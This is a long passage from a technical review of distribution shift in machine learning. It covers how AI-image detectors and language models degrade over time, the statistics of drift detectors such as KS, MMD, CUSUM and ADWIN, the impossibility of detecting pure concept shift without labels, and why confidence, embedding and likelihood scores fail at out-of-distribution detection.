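Detectors of AI-generated images have to keep up with generators that keep getting more realistic. Some researchers have even used a detector's score as a reward when training a generator. *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection* (Pantsios, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven existing detectors on nine collections of images. The oldest, published in 2020, had an average AUC of 47%, slightly worse than guessing. Two others scored below 60%.

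The study then simulated quarterly updates of one of the better detectors during 2025. Its accuracy on images from 19 recent generators rose from 72% to 92%. The first update, with data up to March, also helped with generators that came out later. Accuracy on FLUX.2, released in November, rose by 26 points, though this was a gain of only eight images out of 31. The third update slightly lowered overall accuracy.

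Pantsios and colleagues classify the change as covariate shift, in which the inputs change as new generators appear but the correct label for a given image stays the same. This classification holds as long as generated images contain some trace of their origin. If a generator can produce an image that a camera could also have taken, there is concept shift, because the probability that such an image is fake rises as more people use the generator.

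Researchers found the failures by building new test sets, some from the output of new generators and others from images collected on social media. These tests differ from the detectors' training data in more than age. Images from social media are often edited or compressed, which can mislead a detector even when its training data are recent.

### Language models and later text

The cleanest evidence on how language models age comes from small models trained for the purpose. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* trained a separate 411-million-weight model on each year of three collections of web text. It compared each model's loss on a given year's text with the loss of the model trained on that year, to correct for some years' text being harder to predict. The gap grew smoothly with the number of years between the training and test text, and was larger for old models on new text than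 for new models on old text.

Knowledge of facts drops more sharply. *TiEBe* (2025) asked language models about notable world events. Accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022. For events from 2023 to 2025, it fell clearly, in line with the models' training cutoffs, and most models refused to answer more often. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) generated more than 31,000 forecasting questions from daily news between 2020 and 2024. Over that period, performance fell by an average of 21.55% on true-or-false questions and 11.33% on multiple-choice questions.

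A model's training data may contain the answers to questions from before its cutoff, so its accuracy can drop after the cutoff because it no longer has memorised answers to draw on, even if its general ability is unchanged. The size of the drop can also depend on how the questions are worded. When *Test of Time* (2025) used a language model to rewrite questions about dated events without changing the answers, GPT-4o-mini's drop after the cutoff shrank from 7.6 to 5.0 points, and GPT-4's drop of 1.0 point became a gain of 2.8.

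Later questions may also be harder. *NeoQA* (2025) found that accuracy declined consistently on weekly news quizzes and attributes this mainly to outdated knowledge, but acknowledges that differences between the questions could contribute. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), nine current models scored 6 to 24 points lower on puzzles posted after their training cutoff than on puzzles from 2020 or earlier. Claude Opus 5.5 lost the least and Grok 4.7 the most. With only 56 recent puzzles, just three of the nine drops exceeded twice their standard error. The weaker models may have memorised older puzzles, or the recent puzzles may be harder in ways that affect weaker models more.

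Scores can even rise as the test data gets newer. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* found that two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse at matching citations to scientific papers when the papers were more recent, but better on more recent news questions. The news articles date from 2007 to 2020, years before the models' release, so the improvement is little evidence of how models age. It does show that an average score can hide a trend. Across 19 open models and 12 datasets, predicting the next year's score from the latest year's gave about a third less error than predicting it from the average of all earlier years.

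An old model can still answer questions about new events if it receives the information in its context. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on 150 questions a day about emerging news for two weeks. They averaged 88% accuracy, and the best reached about 95%. Dai and colleagues found that giving models retrieved news articles improved their predictions but did not stop the decline in accuracy. The two results are compatible because a published article can contain the answer to a question about current news, but only evidence for a prediction about future events. Engineers can also continue training a model on newer text, which *TiC-LM* (2025) tests with 114 successive web crawls.

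### Causes that deployment data cannot separate

Yao and colleagues describe a model that predicted flu rates from internet searches. It worked very well in 2008, but in 2013 it predicted twice the true rate. Once the true rate was known, the error was obvious, but its cause was not. Healthy people might have started searching for flu symptoms more often, or different people might have been using the search engine.

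Monitoring a deployed model gives at most A(t, τ) for a single training date t, and only after the correct labels arrive. It doesn't give A(τ, τ), the accuracy of a model trained on the new period, so it can't show whether accuracy fell because the model aged or because the new data are harder. Using the model can also distort the labels. If doctors act on a warning and save the patient, the model's prediction of death looks like a mistake.

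Retraining on recent labelled data provides the missing comparison, but a large improvement doesn't show which kind of shift occurred. Retraining would help both a classifier that had never seen cartoon cats, where only the inputs changed, and one trained before the flip, where the labelling rule changed. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the labels of similar inputs from both periods.

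## What a shift detector can and cannot find

A shift detector is a program that compares recent data with earlier data and raises an alarm when they differ by more than chance would explain. Users may want to know whether the input distribution P(x) has changed, whether the relation between inputs and labels P(y|x) has changed, or whether the deployed model has become less accurate. One of these can change while another does not.

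### Three questions with separate answers

Inputs can change without lowering a model's accuracy. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) studied 14 shifts in the data given to TabPFN and TabICL, two neural networks that read a table of labelled training examples as context. The shift in Adult Income, a set of census records, raised accuracy by 9.4 percentage points, but a standard test for input changes still flagged every batch.

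A change in the inputs can also ruin a model even though P(y|x) stays the same. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the label is 1 if two numbers x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and −1 if they don't. In the first window x₁ is always negative, so a linear classifier can be right every time by predicting 1 whenever x₂ is negative. In the second window x₁ is always positive, and the same classifier is wrong every time. A more flexible model could represent the full rule, but it would need training data from both windows to learn it.

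The damage from a shift therefore depends on the model as well as the data. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) illustrates this with two classifiers trained on different views of the same data. The same shift leaves the first classifier's accuracy unchanged but makes the second fail completely.

In the flip example, the inputs stay the same but their relation to the label changes, and the model fails. A change in this relation can also make a model more accurate. Suppose the default rate among borrowers with a certain profile falls from 20% to 10%. P(y|x) has changed, and a model that predicts repayment for all of them now makes half as many errors.

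A change in a model's inputs may not reflect a change in the world. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the inputs. If a column of incomes switches from dollars to cents, a detector will report a large shift even though the customers are the same.

### Comparing two windows of inputs

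A *two-sample test* compares a reference window of data, often from the time of training, with a current window. It computes a statistic that measures how different they are, then works out what values that statistic would take by chance if both windows came from the same distribution. At 5% significance, the test raises an alarm if the observed value is among the largest 5% of those values.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common choice for a single numerical feature. For each value v, it compares the share of cases at or below v in the two windows, and its statistic is the largest gap between these shares. Engineers with many features often run one test per feature, which produces more false alarms. With 14 independent features and a 5% test on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests,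 which makes each test much stricter. But separate tests miss changes in the relationship between features. If two inputs used to rise together and now move in opposite directions, each may have exactly the same distribution as before.

Kernel tests compare all features at once. A kernel is a measure of similarity between two inputs, such as

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets how quickly it falls. The squared *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is the average similarity within the reference window, plus the average similarity within the current window, minus twice the average similarity between the windows. If the two distributions are the same, these terms cancel apart from sampling noise. With this kernel, the true value is zero only if the distributions are identical.

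To estimate how large the MMD would be by chance, a program can pool the two windows, split the cases randomly into two new windows, and recompute the statistic, perhaps 100 times. This is slow for large windows because the number of comparisons grows with the square of their size. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) instead cut the data into batches, compute distances between batches, and apply a t-test to the results. Cutting 5,000 cases into 50 batches of 100 reduces the comparisons fiftyfold, and avoiding the reshuffling saves more time.

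Another option is to train a classifier to tell the windows apart. The program labels each reference case 0 and each current case 1, trains the classifier on part of the data and tests it on the rest. If the distributions are the same, the classifier can only guess, and its AUC will be about 50%. A clearly higher AUC shows that the inputs have changed. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) points out that dates and running record numbers must be left out, because they separate any two windows even if nothing else has changed.

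*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) compared drift detectors over 30 simulated days of monitoring on the Adult Income data. Many companies use the population stability index (PSI), which sorts a feature's values into bins and sums a measure of how much each bin's share differs between the reference data and new data. They set the alarm at 0.2. With 50 cases a day and no shift, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. By a standard approximation, with ten bins and a large reference sample, PSI averages about 9/n by chance, where n is the number of new cases. At n = 50, this is 0.18 for every feature, close to the threshold. At 200 cases a day, PSI gave false alarms on only 1.6 days.

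When Singh gradually increased the ages in the data by up to 20 years, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on up to 90% of days and the classifier on up to 46%. The kernel test with default settings almost never did, probably because only one of 14 features had changed. Singh writes that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed counts are the same with and without it. They are also below the 1.5 days in 30 that a single 5% test should produce by chance, so the alarm rule may have been stricter than stated.

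### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a feature's mean shifts by d standard deviations, and each window has n independent cases. The difference between the two window means has a standard error of √(2/n), in units of the feature's standard deviation. A two-sided test at 5% significance raises an alarm if the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For it to do so 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting d = 2.80 · √(2/n) gives

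n = 2 · 2.80² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

If ages have a standard deviation of 10 years, detecting a 5-year rise in the average (d = 0.5) requires about 63 cases per window. Detecting a 1-year rise (d = 0.1) requires about 1,570. If the reference window is very large, only the current window adds noise, so it needs about half as many cases.

Error rates need even more data because errors are rare. The variance of a single right-or-wrong result with error rate p is p(1 − p). To detect a rise from 5% to 7%, each window needs about

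n = 2.80² · (0.05 · 0.95 + 0.07 · 0.93) / 0.02² ≈ 2,200

labelled cases. A clinic that confirms 20 diagnoses a day would take 110 days to fill one window, although the model is making 40% more errors.

These figures assume independent cases. Correlated cases carry less information, as in a persistent series. With an average correlation of 0.3, 100 cases carry about as much information as three independent ones, and adding more barely helps.

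Very large windows have the opposite problem. With a million cases in each, the test will usually detect a shift of 0.004 standard deviations, or about two weeks for the ages above. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a study of supply-chain models in which every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice.

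### Monitoring the error rate

If correct labels arrive soon after the predictions, engineers can monitor the model's errors directly. According to the survey *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), methods that track a model's behaviour or performance are the most widely studied and used.

The *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, does this without a fixed window. It keeps a running total M, which starts at 0. After each labelled case, the program updates it:

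M ← max(0, M + e − v)

Here e is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, and v is an allowance slightly above the normal error rate. The program raises an alarm when M exceeds a threshold. Suppose the normal error rate is 5% and v is 0.06. Each error adds 0.94 and each correct prediction subtracts 0.06, so M tends to fall by 0.01 per case and usually stays near zero. If the error rate rises to 7%, M tends to gain 0.01 per case and eventually crosses the threshold. The Page–Hinkley test is a close variant that measures errors against their running average.

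The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks the error rate p since monitoring began and its standard error s. It stores both values from when p + s was lowest, and raises an alarm when p + s exceeds the stored p by three times the stored s. Because p is an average over the whole period, it responds slowly to a change late in a long stream.

*Adaptive windowing*, or ADWIN, keeps a window of recent results that grows while nothing seems to change. It repeatedly tries splitting the window into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, it reports a change and discards the older part. The window is long in stable periods, which gives precise averages, and short after a change.

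ADWIN's threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from its expected value, whatever the distribution. The threshold also has to allow for the many cuts the program tries. For two parts of n cases each, it is √(ln(4/δ′)/n), where δ′ is the tolerated false-alarm probability divided by the window length. If the tolerated probability is 5%, a gap of 2 percentage points passes the threshold only when each part has about 39,000 cases, compared with 2,200 for a single planned test. The versions in common use have a lower threshold when errors are rare, because rare errors have low variance.

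### False alarms against delay

With a lower threshold, any of these detectors will react sooner but also raise more false alarms. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (Evans and G'Sell, 2021) describes the two standard measures: the average time to a false alarm when nothing changes, and the average delay in detecting a real change. For a given average time to a false alarm, CUSUM keeps the delay as short as possible, or nearly so.

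They write CUSUM in a form that makes the trade easy to calculate:

R ← max(1, R) · λ

Here λ is the probability of the latest observation after the change divided by its probability before the change. If the error rate rises from 5% to 7%, an error multiplies R by 7/5 = 1.4 and a correct prediction multiplies it by 93/95 ≈ 0.98. If the alarm sounds when R reaches A, the average time to a false alarm is at least A cases. After the change, the logarithm of R grows by about 0.0038 per case, so the delay is roughly ln(A)/0.0038, or about 1,800 cases for A = 1,000 and 2,400 for A = 10,000. Making the guaranteed average time to a false alarm ten times longer therefore adds only about 600 cases of delay. But this calculation uses the exact size of the change, which an engineer rarely knows in advance.

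Oda compared detectors at their default settings on artificial streams of 20,000 cases. In two kinds of stream the labelling rule changed halfway, in a third only the inputs changed, and in a fourth nothing changed.

| Detector | Runs with false alarms | Missed changes | Delay (cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% on one kind of rule change | 56–5,320 |
| DDM | 65% | 5% | 21–660 |
| Page–Hinkley | 13% | 5% | 90–690 |
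| Classifier on inputs only | 0% | All rule changes | 1,000 |
| Oda's two classifiers | 0% | 0% | 500–1,650 |

Oda then looked for settings that gave no false alarms on unchanging data. Every DDM setting tested gave false alarms. Page–Hinkley gave none, but only with a threshold so high that it missed every change in one kind of stream.

Oda's method trains two classifiers to tell the windows apart, one using only the inputs and the other using both inputs and labels. If the labels help, the label depends on time given the input, which is the definition of concept shift. The method did best here, but Oda also designed the comparison. It raised no false alarms in 40 runs, though its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9%. It also can't separate the two kinds of shift if the windows' inputs barely overlap, because it then has almost no similar inputs whose labels it can compare.

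Scores like these also depend on how researchers count alarms. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) counts an alarm as a true detection only if it comes within a permitted delay after the change, and treats further alarms in that period as repeats rather than false alarms. A permitted delay of 1,000 cases would turn some of Oda's slower detections into false alarms. Real data are harder to score because usually nobody knows when they changed. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* therefore inserts artificial changes, such as swapped labels or permuted features, into seven real data streams.

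Late labels further delay the detection of concept shift. When Oda held labels back by 1,000 cases, the delay rose from 1,300 to 2,300 cases, while the detection of input changes was unaffected. In practice, labels can take 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans, according to Solozobov.

### Concept shift without labels

Label-free detectors avoid this wait, but they cannot detect a pure concept shift, in which P(y|x) changes and P(x) does not. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when T, any statistic computed from the inputs, exceeds a threshold. The distribution of T depends only on the distribution of the inputs, which hasn't changed, so the alarm is exactly as likely after the shift as before it. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate will raise an alarm after the shift 5% of the time, however many cases it processes.

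T can be very complex. The result covers a fixed network's predictions, confidence scores and embeddings, because the network computes them all from the inputs. It also covers disagreement between several fixed networks. When cases depend on one another, the only extra condition is that the joint distribution of the whole input sequence stays the same.

Solozobov confirmed this on 1.37 million loans from 2008 to 2018. He trained a simple model on the first year and monitored its inputs and outputs with four label-free measures. He then flipped up to 25% of the default labels in later years without changing the inputs. None of the four measures changed, which was guaranteed because none of them uses the labels. Solozobov presents this result as a check on the software rather than a discovery. In a companion study of about 590,000 card transactions, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground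 Truth* (Solozobov, 2026), label-free monitoring likewise detected no pure concept shift, though it detected every shift that altered the inputs.

In the loan data, borrowers and lending standards changed so much over the decade that all four measures exceeded their alarm thresholds every year from 2012, whether or not the labels were flipped. An operator therefore could not have used the alarms to tell whether the labelling rule had changed.

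*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) extends the result to cases where the inputs change slightly. Let δ be the total variation distance between the input distributions before and after the shift, meaning the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. An alarm based on the inputs is one such event, so its probability can rise by at most δ. Balanced accuracy, the average of the alarm rate after a shift and the no-alarm rate without one, therefore cannot exceed ½(1 + δ). This limit is 50%, the same as guessing, at δ = 0 and 55% at δ = 0.1.

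Sanderink's main test used a model that ranks up to 100 US stocks by expected return. A second model predicted how wrong each ranking would be, and Sanderink combined these predictions into a daily warning. Its AUC for identifying bad days was about 55%. The same kind of warning reached an AUC of 95.5% on 10,000 photographs when the shift was visible damage such as blur. When Sanderink changed only the photographs' labels, the AUC was exactly 50%. A CUSUM chart that used partial information about actual returns reached 79.6% on the stocks. The stock results come from simulated trading with tree-based models, but the bound also applies to neural networks.

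### When inputs give a concept shift away

A common reply is that pure concept shifts are rare outside experiments, because whatever changes the relation often changes the inputs too. Oda found some evidence for this in INSECTS, a set of recordings of flying insects at different temperatures, where both the inputs and the relation changed at all five documented change points. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) similarly describes a model that predicts which customers will leave, where a change in the customers' features can be a visible sign that the relation has changed.

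Input changes are most useful when one knows how they are connected to the labels. Evans and G'Sell consider a dengue outbreak in which more patients have the disease but its symptoms stay the same. As in the pneumonia example, this label shift changes P(y|x), but it also makes the symptoms more common, so a detector can find it without labels. Suppose the share of patients with dengue rises from 10% to 30%, and a classifier gives each patient an accurate probability A of having had dengue before the outbreak. The likelihood ratio for CUSUM is then

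λ = 2.22 · A + 0.78

A patient with a 90% probability of disease multiplies R by 2.8, and one with a 5% probability multiplies it by 0.89. The method doesn't need confirmed diagnoses, but it assumes that the disease still looks the same, which unlabelled data alone can't confirm.

Other methods look for input changes likely to matter to a particular model. Sethi and Kantardzic count how many inputs fall in the region where a classifier is uncertain. On ten datasets, this method gave far fewer false alarms than tests on the features and performed about as well as a detector that used labels. *STUDD* (Cerqueira et al., 2021) trains a second model to imitate the deployed one and applies a Page–Hinkley test to the imitation errors. Nguyen and colleagues briefly retrain the last layers of a network to disagree with its original predictions on a new batch while staying correct on a few labelled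 old cases. If this is easy, the new batch probably differs from the old data in a way that matters.

Nguyen and colleagues' method detected most of the harmful shifts in their tests and, among methods with similar sensitivity, raised false alarms on the fewest harmless shifts. It still raised an alarm on nearly every batch for two of the seven harmless shifts. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that no monitor of this type can track harm perfectly. Under covariate shift, accuracy depends on how many inputs move into the region where the model makes mistakes, and without labels nobody knows exactly where that region is.

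All these methods can detect a concept shift only through its effect on the inputs. In Solozobov's loan study, adding flipped labels to an input shift did not change any of the measures, so the alarm did not reflect the size of the concept shift. The methods are also weakest against people who try to avoid detection. A fraudster who makes fraudulent payments look like ordinary ones changes P(y|x) while keeping P(x) almost the same. It is reasonable to collect some labels after a label-free alarm, but the absence of an alarm is poor evidence that the relation between inputs and labels still holds.

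### Model loss and shift

When labels are available, a rising loss shows that the model is doing worse. As with accuracy in the previous section, part of the rise may come from harder data, which retraining can't fix. Hinder and colleagues prove that, if the best achievable loss stays constant, a well-trained model's loss rises exactly when retraining would help. If the best achievable loss changes, the model's loss can rise when retraining wouldn't help, or stay flat when it would.

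For example, suppose annotators start mislabeling more cases at random. The measured error rate rises, but the best rule is the same as before and a new model would do no better. Now suppose annotators used to mislabel 20% of cases and have stopped, while the correct label has changed for a different 20% of inputs. The old model's error rate is 20% before and after, so a loss monitor would not detect the change, even though a retrained model could make no errors.

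Loss also depends on what the model can represent. *Investigating the Suitability of Concept Drift Detection for Detecting Leakages* (2024), a paper on water networks, notes that a real shift may not show up in the loss of a model too simple to fit the data. Conversely, a change in the mix of classes can alter the loss even if the relation is unchanged.

Hinder and colleagues measured the effect on 11 datasets with eight kinds of model, mostly decision trees and other simple classifiers. Accuracy fell in every case when only the labelling rule changed, and in nearly every case when only the inputs changed. A loss monitor would therefore often have raised an alarm without any concept shift. In Oda's comparison, the error monitors raised alarms on the stream where only the inputs had changed, even after calibration to avoid false alarms.

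Some researchers therefore test for harm directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) counts a shift as harmful only if the model's average loss since deployment rises too far above its original level. This matches what many users care about, but the average changes slowly once it covers many cases. If the error rate is 5% for 10,000 cases and 7% for the next 1,000, the average rises only to about 5.2%.

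A monitor of prediction quality can miss even a very large shift. In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) considers a detector that scores how well each label fits its input under the true relation. If the input and label are normally distributed and their means move together along the line that predicts the label from the input, the distribution of scores stays exactly the same, however far the data move. A model that had learned the true relation everywhere would need no retraining, but a network that had learned it only near the old data might, because its own errors could rise while the distribution of those scores stayed the same.

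## Why a network's confidence and features are unreliable signs of shift

A test on a window of data can show that the inputs have changed, but a radiologist may want to know whether to trust a network's reading of one scan. *Out-of-distribution detection* means deciding whether a single input came from a different distribution than the training data. An input is *familiar* if it came from the training distribution and *unfamiliar* otherwise.

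A single input provides little evidence about a distribution. In the pneumonia example, an epidemic makes the disease more common, but each X-ray still looks like earlier ones, so no single X-ray reveals the shift. Researchers therefore mostly test detectors on inputs that the training distribution would almost never produce, such as a photograph of an airplane given to a network that sorts cats from dogs.

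Most detectors reuse the network that makes the predictions, and rely on it being less confident about unfamiliar inputs or giving them unusual embeddings.

### Scores and measures

A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The simplest score is the highest of these probabilities, and a low value is suspicious. This score depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 10 and 5 give 99.3%, as do logits of 2 and −3. The *energy* score, −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)), also depends on their overall level. It is about −10 for the first pair and −2 for the second, and a higher energy is more suspicious.

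The *Mahalanobis distance* uses the embedding e instead, usually from the layer just before the logits. From the training data, a program computes the mean embedding μ_c of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how embeddings spread around their class means. The score is the smallest value, over all classes, of

(e − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ_c)

A deviation of 2 adds 4 to the score in a direction where the standard deviation is 1, but only 0.25 where it is 4.

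Researchers grade a score by its AUC (here called AUROC), the chance that it ranks a random unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a random familiar one. The other common measure is the *false-positive rate at 95% recall*, the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Random guessing would give a rate of 95%.

Even a moderately good detector can raise mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector flags half of these and 5% of the familiar inputs. It flags 50 unfamiliar inputs and 495 familiar ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct.

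### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no refinement of these scores can make them reliable. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training rewards a classifier only for learning features that separate its training classes.
2. An unfamiliar input may differ from familiar ones only in features that the network never learned. Its embedding then looks familiar, and so does every score computed from that embedding, including the logits.
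3. Where the embeddings do differ, they may differ in only a few directions, which depend on the unfamiliar data. A distance computed from familiar data can't give those directions extra weight.
4. Low confidence means doubt about which known label is correct. A familiar input can be ambiguous, and an unfamiliar one can fit a known label very well.

The first premise implies that training doesn't reward a network for learning other features, but the network may still learn them. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how often detection fails.

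Li and colleagues trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. It classified 95% of test images correctly. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' embeddings almost entirely overlapped the cats'. A network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks without any feature that separates cats from dogs. Using the Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs gave an AUC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

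It is easy to find failures in a network with only three classes, so Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For each network they trained an *oracle*, a linear classifier that learns from embeddings labeled as familiar or unfamiliar. A real detector never has those labels. Even the oracle made errors on difficult unfamiliar images, and Li and colleagues call these errors irreducible for any method based on the same features. They aren't a strict lower bound, since a nonlinear classifier might separate embeddings that a linear one can't. But the Mahalanobis distance did much worse than even the linear oracle.

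Much of the shortfall came from irrelevant directions in the embeddings. Li and colleagues computed the directions in which familiar and unfamiliar embeddings together vary most, and kept whichever number of them, between 32 and 256, worked best. This raised the AUC of the Mahalanobis distance by over 10 points on average. However, the directions that helped with one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others.

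The oracle also has an unfair advantage because it can learn to recognise one particular dataset. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted linear detectors to the embeddings of 11 ImageNet networks. The average AUC was 98.9% on new images from an unfamiliar dataset used in fitting, but 91.7% on a dataset that was left out. So part of the gap between ordinary detectors and the oracle can't be closed without knowing in advance what the unfamiliar data will be.

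Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap using a different signal, how a network responds when parts of it are switched off. Across 19 settings, a classifier given the answers reached AUCs of 87% to 100%, and no ordinary detector closed the gap. Balachandran also traced one apparent failure to a faulty test. A detector for scanned documents had an AUC of 32.6%, worse than guessing, because the supposedly unfamiliar class, memos, was in the training data. When memos were removed from training, the AUC rose to 91.1%.

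### Doubt about the label

Confidence scores did poorly on a larger set of 14 networks, which Li and colleagues tested with ImageNet as the familiar data and three collections of unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, detectors using the highest class probability wrongly accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar images as familiar, on average. Detectors using energy and two other scores computed from the logits also averaged over 60%.

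Some of the errors come from ambiguous familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to give. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with unfamiliar ones, the AUC fell to about 60%. A network's mistakes on familiar data cause the same problem. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) studied networks trained on partly wrong labels and found that 93.2% of these mistakes had low confidence, with scores that overlapped those of unfamiliar inputs.

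Other errors occur when a network confidently labels unfamiliar images. A small network trained to tell cars from trucks classified dogs as trucks with nearly the same confidence as real trucks. Large networks were about as confident on photographs of striped textures as on ImageNet images, so every confidence score did little better than guessing at telling the two apart.

The language test used BART, a text model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on familiar sentence pairs, but it also accepted 95–96% of pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, and 83–88% from QNLI, which comes from questions about Wikipedia. The SNLI result is no better than guessing, though it may not be a serious failure. SNLI uses the same three labels, so there is little reason to reject its pairs if the model labels them correctly.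 Accepting QNLI pairs is harder to justify because QNLI is a different task.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) had already given a theoretical reason to distrust confidence. It concerns networks built from rectified linear units, which output max(0, t) for an input t. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each. A straight line outwards from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from there every logit changes at a constant rate. For example, if a network's two logits are 2r and r at distance r from the origin, the higher probability is 1/(1 + e^(−r)), which is 99.3% at r = 5 and 99.995% at r = 10.

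The theorem requires only that no two classes have logits with identical slopes, so it covers nearly every direction in nearly every such network. It doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded. It also concerns inputs very far from the training data, whereas detection failed on the dogs because they were too close to the cats.

### Ensembles and Bayesian uncertainty

Another approach is to measure the uncertainty that comes from having limited training data. A Bayesian method keeps a probability distribution over the weights instead of one setting, and an ensemble approximates this by training several networks separately. The variation in predictions across the possible networks is called *epistemic uncertainty*. It differs from the uncertainty caused by noisy labels, which more data can't remove.

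Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, although unfamiliar inputs remain just as likely. Suppose we fit the line y = ax to n examples, where x and the noise in y each have variance 1. The standard error of the slope is about 1/√n, so the standard error of a prediction at x is about |x|/√n. The model's uncertainty at x = 10 therefore falls from about 1 with 100 examples to 0.1 with 10,000, even though that input is still far outside the training data.

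They found the same effect in a Bayesian classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added familiar examples, its detection of unfamiliar images worsened toward that of an ordinary classifier. But this classifier was a single linear layer on fixed features, much like the line above. A more flexible model can fit the familiar data in many ways that differ elsewhere, so disagreement far from the data may last much longer as examples are added. Disagreement still won't help detect cats when every member of an ensemble has learned features that dogs and cats share.

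*Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) does not use out-of-distribution detection as a benchmark for epistemic uncertainty, on the grounds that the two need not go together.

### Likelihood under a generative model

Rejecting inputs with a low density p(x) fails even in one dimension with a perfect generative model, although such a model seems better suited to the task because it learns the input distribution. For example, Li and colleagues consider familiar data from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar data from N(2, 1).

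The familiar density is 0.054 at x = 2 and only 0.0044 at x = −3, so the rule treats −3 as much more suspicious. But what matters is how much more often unfamiliar data produce each value. Dividing the unfamiliar density by the familiar one gives

exp(−(x − 2)²/2) / exp(−x²/2) = exp(2x − 2)

This ratio is 7.4 at x = 2 and 0.0003 at x = −3. If half of all inputs are unfamiliar, an input of 2 has an 88% chance of being unfamiliar and an input of −3 has a 0.03% chance. Ranking inputs by how low their density is under the familiar distribution gives an AUC of 85.5%, while ranking them by x gives 92.1%, the best possible. If the unfamiliar data came from N(−2, 1) instead, the ratio at −3 would be 55, and that input would probably be unfamiliar. The familiar distribution is the same in both cases, so knowing it perfectly isn't enough to tell which inputs are likely to be unfamiliar.

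With images, flagging low-density inputs as unfamiliar can do worse than guessing. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and house numbers 2.389, where a lower number means a higher density. Over the 3,072 values in each image, the log-likelihood of the house numbers was about 3,300 bits higher on average. Two other kinds of generative model also assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers.

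One reason is that the probability of a region depends on its volume as well as its density. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the densest point is the origin, yet almost every sample lies about 55 units from it. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) argues that a model can assign high density to a region with so little volume that the model would almost never generate a sample there. According to *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026), earlier work showed that the problem can arise even when the model fits the familiar data perfectly.

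*Typicality* tests therefore check whether an input resembles a usual sample instead of whether its density is high. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) lists results for models trained on CIFAR-10. One typicality test reached an AUC of 87.0% on house numbers, but only 54.8% on CIFAR-100, whose photographs are of similar kinds of object. The result also depends on which property the test measures. In the high-dimensional normal distribution, the origin has a very unusual length but an ordinary average coordinate.

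Other methods compare the density of familiar data with a stand-in for the density of unfamiliar data. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) lists several stand-ins that researchers have tried, including background statistics and the output of a data compressor. These methods compute the right kind of ratio, but the quality of the result depends on how well the stand-in matches the unfamiliar density.

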